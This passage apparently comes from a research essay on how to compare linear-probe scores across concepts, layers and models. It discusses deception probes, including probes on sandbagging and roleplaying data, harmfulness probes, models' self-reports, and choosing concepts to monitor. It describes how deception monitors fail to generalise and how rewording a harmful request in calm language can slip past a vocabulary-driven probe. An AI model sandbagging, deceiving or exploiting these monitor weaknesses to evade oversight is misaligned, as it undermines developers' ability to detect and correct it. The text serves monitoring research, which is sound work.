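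Ranking the four base models against each other is less justified. The table shows their AUROCs on XSTest and OR-Bench, which both contain harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful.

| Base model | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |

The largest model ranks first on both test sets, but the order of the other three reverses. Using a second test set is an easy way to check whether a ranking of models depends on the choice of texts.

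### What a model represents and what it reports

A within-concept comparison can also be between a model's activations and its answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, studied how strongly speakers emphasize each word of a sentence. They used audiobook recordings in which each word is labeled with one of three levels of emphasis, computed from pitch, loudness and duration. The language model, Qwen3.8 27B, received only the text.

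| Source of the prediction | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Each word's most common label in the training data | 62.0 |
| Linear probe on the word embeddings | 62.9 |
| Linear probe on the best layer | 66.7 |
| The model's answer, with no examples | 58.6 |
| The model's answer, with 500 example sentences | 62.0 |

All five rows use the same labels and test words, so label entropy and label balance can't explain the 4.7-point gap between the best layer and the model's best answers. The difference between the two probes shows that the activations contain information from the context, beyond the word's identity.

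One objection is that the probe was trained on about 2 million labeled words, while the model was given at most 500 labeled sentences. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reply that training makes the probe more precise but doesn't help the model. They also tested whether the model's errors came only from misplaced thresholds between the three levels. Recalibrating its answers on 500 sentences raised accuracy to only 62.3%, and rephrasing the question didn't help.

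The model's answers reflect some context. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked at words that readers emphasize in some sentences but not in others, and measured how well three methods separate the two cases. The AUROC was 0.52 for the probe on word embeddings, 0.63 for the model's answers and 0.69 for the probe on the best layer. Measured as improvement over the word-embedding probe, the answers reflect nearly two thirds of the context that the best-layer probe detects.

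The remaining gap doesn't show that the model identifies where the emphasis falls but fails to report it. Each label records one person's reading of a sentence, and two readers of the same text agree on only 64% of the labels. The probe was trained to predict these particular labels, whereas the model's answers may reflect a different but reasonable reading. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis consider this the most likely explanation for the gap. Their title is justified in the sense they give "represented", which is only that a linear classifier can recover the labels.

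This comparison works because both scores concern the same target, as in Dai and colleagues' comparison of decodable and used information. It would not show whether the model represents emphasis more strongly than, say, sarcasm.

### Does the score belong to the named concept?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for linear probes that separate honest from deceptive responses in Llama-3.3-70B. Similar probes on five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, also do well on new examples from the probes' training dataset, with an average AUROC of about 0.9. But their average across 30 tests on a different deception dataset was 0.468, slightly worse than chance.

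The three datasets covered roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In all five models, probes trained on roleplaying usually gave deceptive sandbagging responses lower scores than honest ones, with AUROCs from 0.16 to 0.27. Reversing the sign of the probes would raise the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but knowing that a reversal was needed would require labeled examples of sandbagging.

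Format may be part of the explanation. The roleplaying responses are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging responses are answers to multiple-choice questions. Even in the 1-billion-parameter model, probes trained on sandbagging had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on new sandbagging examples, which suggests that they used a simple cue. These results don't refute the findings for the 70-billion-parameter model, especially since that model wrote all the responses and the smaller ones only read them.

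Deception is hard to rank against other concepts in the smaller models because its AUROC ranges from 0.16 to 1.00 depending on the training and test data. That range is much wider than the gaps that usually separate two concepts. Comparing model sizes is difficult for the same reason. On the roleplaying dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.91 to 0.94 as Llama grew from 1 to 3 to 8 billion parameters. If the probes detect deception only in this dataset, the rise is evidence about roleplaying dialogues, not deception in general.

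Probes for harmful requests may only be detecting vocabulary. To test this, Tsatsos compared the probes with classifiers that see only the text of the prompt, much as Garg did when estimating floors for truth and user attributes. On XSTest, where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts, the best text classifier had an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 for the lowest-scoring probe. On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640, and the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20.

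The base models' probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes seem to detect a mixture of harmfulness and alarming content, so a high score shouldn't count as a high score for harmfulness when a researcher compares harmfulness with another concept.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how accurately a probe can detect a concept after training without any examples of it. For a concept such as "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe. They then collected images without horses that this probe had wrongly classified as containing horses, and trained a second probe to distinguish these from other images without horses. When tested on detecting the actual concepts, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy across 148 concepts and the second probes averaged 74%, where chance is 50%.

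Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. One reason to doubt this is that the ordinary probe selected the second probe's training images. If the network sometimes mistakes a cow for a horse, the second probe could learn the network's real direction for horses from pictures of cows. The experiment still shows that a probe can achieve high accuracy even if its training data contained no examples of the concept.

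Testing each probe on the other concepts' labels is a more direct check. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences that were each labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and topic. Each probe was accurate on its own concept and close to chance on the others, so a high score for tense, for example, didn't come from detecting sentiment.

Passing this test does not guarantee that the concepts are separate in the model's behavior. When Mueller and colleagues steered the model with the feature most closely tied to one concept, they often changed several concepts in its output.

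Models' own ratings can fail the same check. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi asked eight models to rate their wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9 during conversations, and compared each rating with linear probes for all four states. They first checked that steering along each probe's direction changed the model's responses in the expected way. The rating followed the probe for its own state more closely than the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state, about the 8 expected by chance.

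The ratings were somewhat specific, since on average they favored their own probe more than they did after Martorell and Bianchi shuffled the probes among the states. But a model rating its interest higher than its wellbeing is weak evidence that its interest is stronger. Asking the question also shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, so a rating may describe a state that the question helped create.

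### What each kind of claim must report

The claim that a model represents deception more than honesty is hard to support if every text is either honest or deceptive, because one probe detects both. Reversing the signs of a deception probe's weights and constant turns it into an honesty probe with the same accuracy, log-loss and AUROC. Variance explained is also the same, because swapping the labels doesn't change the two average activations or the distance between them. Precision can differ, but mainly because one label is more common or easier to flag.

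The claim that a model represents deception more than honesty is meaningful only with a third class for comparison, such as texts that make no assertion. One probe can then separate deceptive texts from these neutral ones, and another can separate honest texts from them. The ranking will depend on which neutral texts are used, so the claim has to specify them. Someone might also mean that the model behaves deceptively more often than honestly, which has to be tested by counting responses.

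| Claim | What to hold fixed and report | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept across layers | The same texts, labels and probe family; the score at every layer and on the word embeddings; the variation between training runs | This probe family reads the concept better at one layer than at another |
| Same concept across checkpoints | The same texts, labels and probe training; a control score for each checkpoint; the unit, if the claim is about size | The concept became easier or harder to read during training, which does not show that the model relies on it more or less |
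| Same concept across models | The same texts and labels; loss or AUROC on new examples; equal numbers of dimensions; a text-only baseline; a second test set | The concept is easier to read in one model, for texts like those tested |
| Two concepts in one model | One set of texts labeled for both; equal numbers and proportions of labels; the quality of each set of labels; floors and ceilings; results for every declared probe; each probe's score on the other concept's labels | One concept is easier to read under the stated measure, or the pair has no ranking because the order changes |
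| "The model represents deception more than honesty" | Everything required for two concepts; a stated neutral class; tests on several kinds of deception and honesty | Deceptive texts are easier to tell from the neutral ones than honest texts are; with only two classes, there is nothing to rank |

Many researchers would find the requirements for comparing two concepts demanding. Requiring all declared probes to agree already leaves many pairs unranked, and few existing datasets label the same texts for two safety-relevant concepts. But such a dataset could be built. To compare deception with harmfulness, it would need equal numbers of texts that are deceptive and harmless (a bluff in a card game), honest and harmful (accurate instructions for making a poison), both deceptive and harmful, and neither.

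Perfect balance may not be necessary if the only concern is that one probe picks up the other concept. Mueller and colleagues made pairs of concepts correlated in the training data, and their probes' output matched the intended labels about as well as before until the correlation exceeded 0.5. The correlation may well be higher than that in ordinary collections of harmful prompts, since people who write examples of deception tend to choose harmful ones.

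### Choosing what to monitor

A wrong ranking matters most when a developer uses it to decide which concepts to monitor. In the experiment by Weckauff and colleagues, the probe for self-assessment was usually the better one. A developer who can run only one monitor might therefore watch for models that consider themselves misaligned. That monitor could miss the models fine-tuned on insecure code, security advice and legal advice, which gave many harmful answers but always identified with the aligned system.

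Even a correct ranking of representations wouldn't settle which concept to monitor. Suppose a company handles a million conversations a day and can review 10,000 alerts. Concept A occurs in 20 conversations, and its probe would catch 95% of them within that limit. Concept B occurs in 1,000 conversations, and its probe would catch 40%. Monitoring A would find 19 cases a day and monitoring B would find 400, so A is the better choice only if a case of A does more than about 21 times as much harm as a case of B. The strength of each representation affects this calculation only through the share of cases its probe catches.

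That share has to be measured on data like the data the monitor will run on. Tsatsos set each base model's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, and at those thresholds the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A deception monitor trained on roleplaying could do even worse if the smaller models' results carry over, since it would tend to score honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagged ones.

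A detector can be accurate without using a strong representation, or any representation at all. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a recurrent network, which processes a whole sentence, on random vectors that contained no information from any language model. It predicted emphasis with 66.6% accuracy, almost the same as the linear probe on the best layer of Qwen3.8 27B, but only the probe's accuracy is evidence about Qwen.

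The best detector for one concept may be a probe for a different concept. *Don't Ask* reports that in LLaMA 8B, the model's rating of its own wellbeing had an association of 0.77 with the probe for interest and only 0.10 with the probe for wellbeing. The interest probe is therefore the better predictor of the wellbeing rating, but this does not justify concluding that the model represents interest more strongly than wellbeing.

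Using a correlated cue is acceptable in a monitor as long as the cue remains reliable. It becomes a weakness when someone can change the cue without changing the behavior, for example by rewording a harmful request in calm language. Developers who expect such changes have a practical reason to use reworded prompts, new formats and examples from other sources to test whether the probe detects the concept itself.

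A low score is also a poor reason to stop monitoring a concept. The probe may have been trained on too few examples, or the network may encode the concept in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A developer who compared Checkervarty's three probes after training each on 22 synthetic examples could have dropped the instruction-following probe, even though it works as well as the others with enough suitable data.
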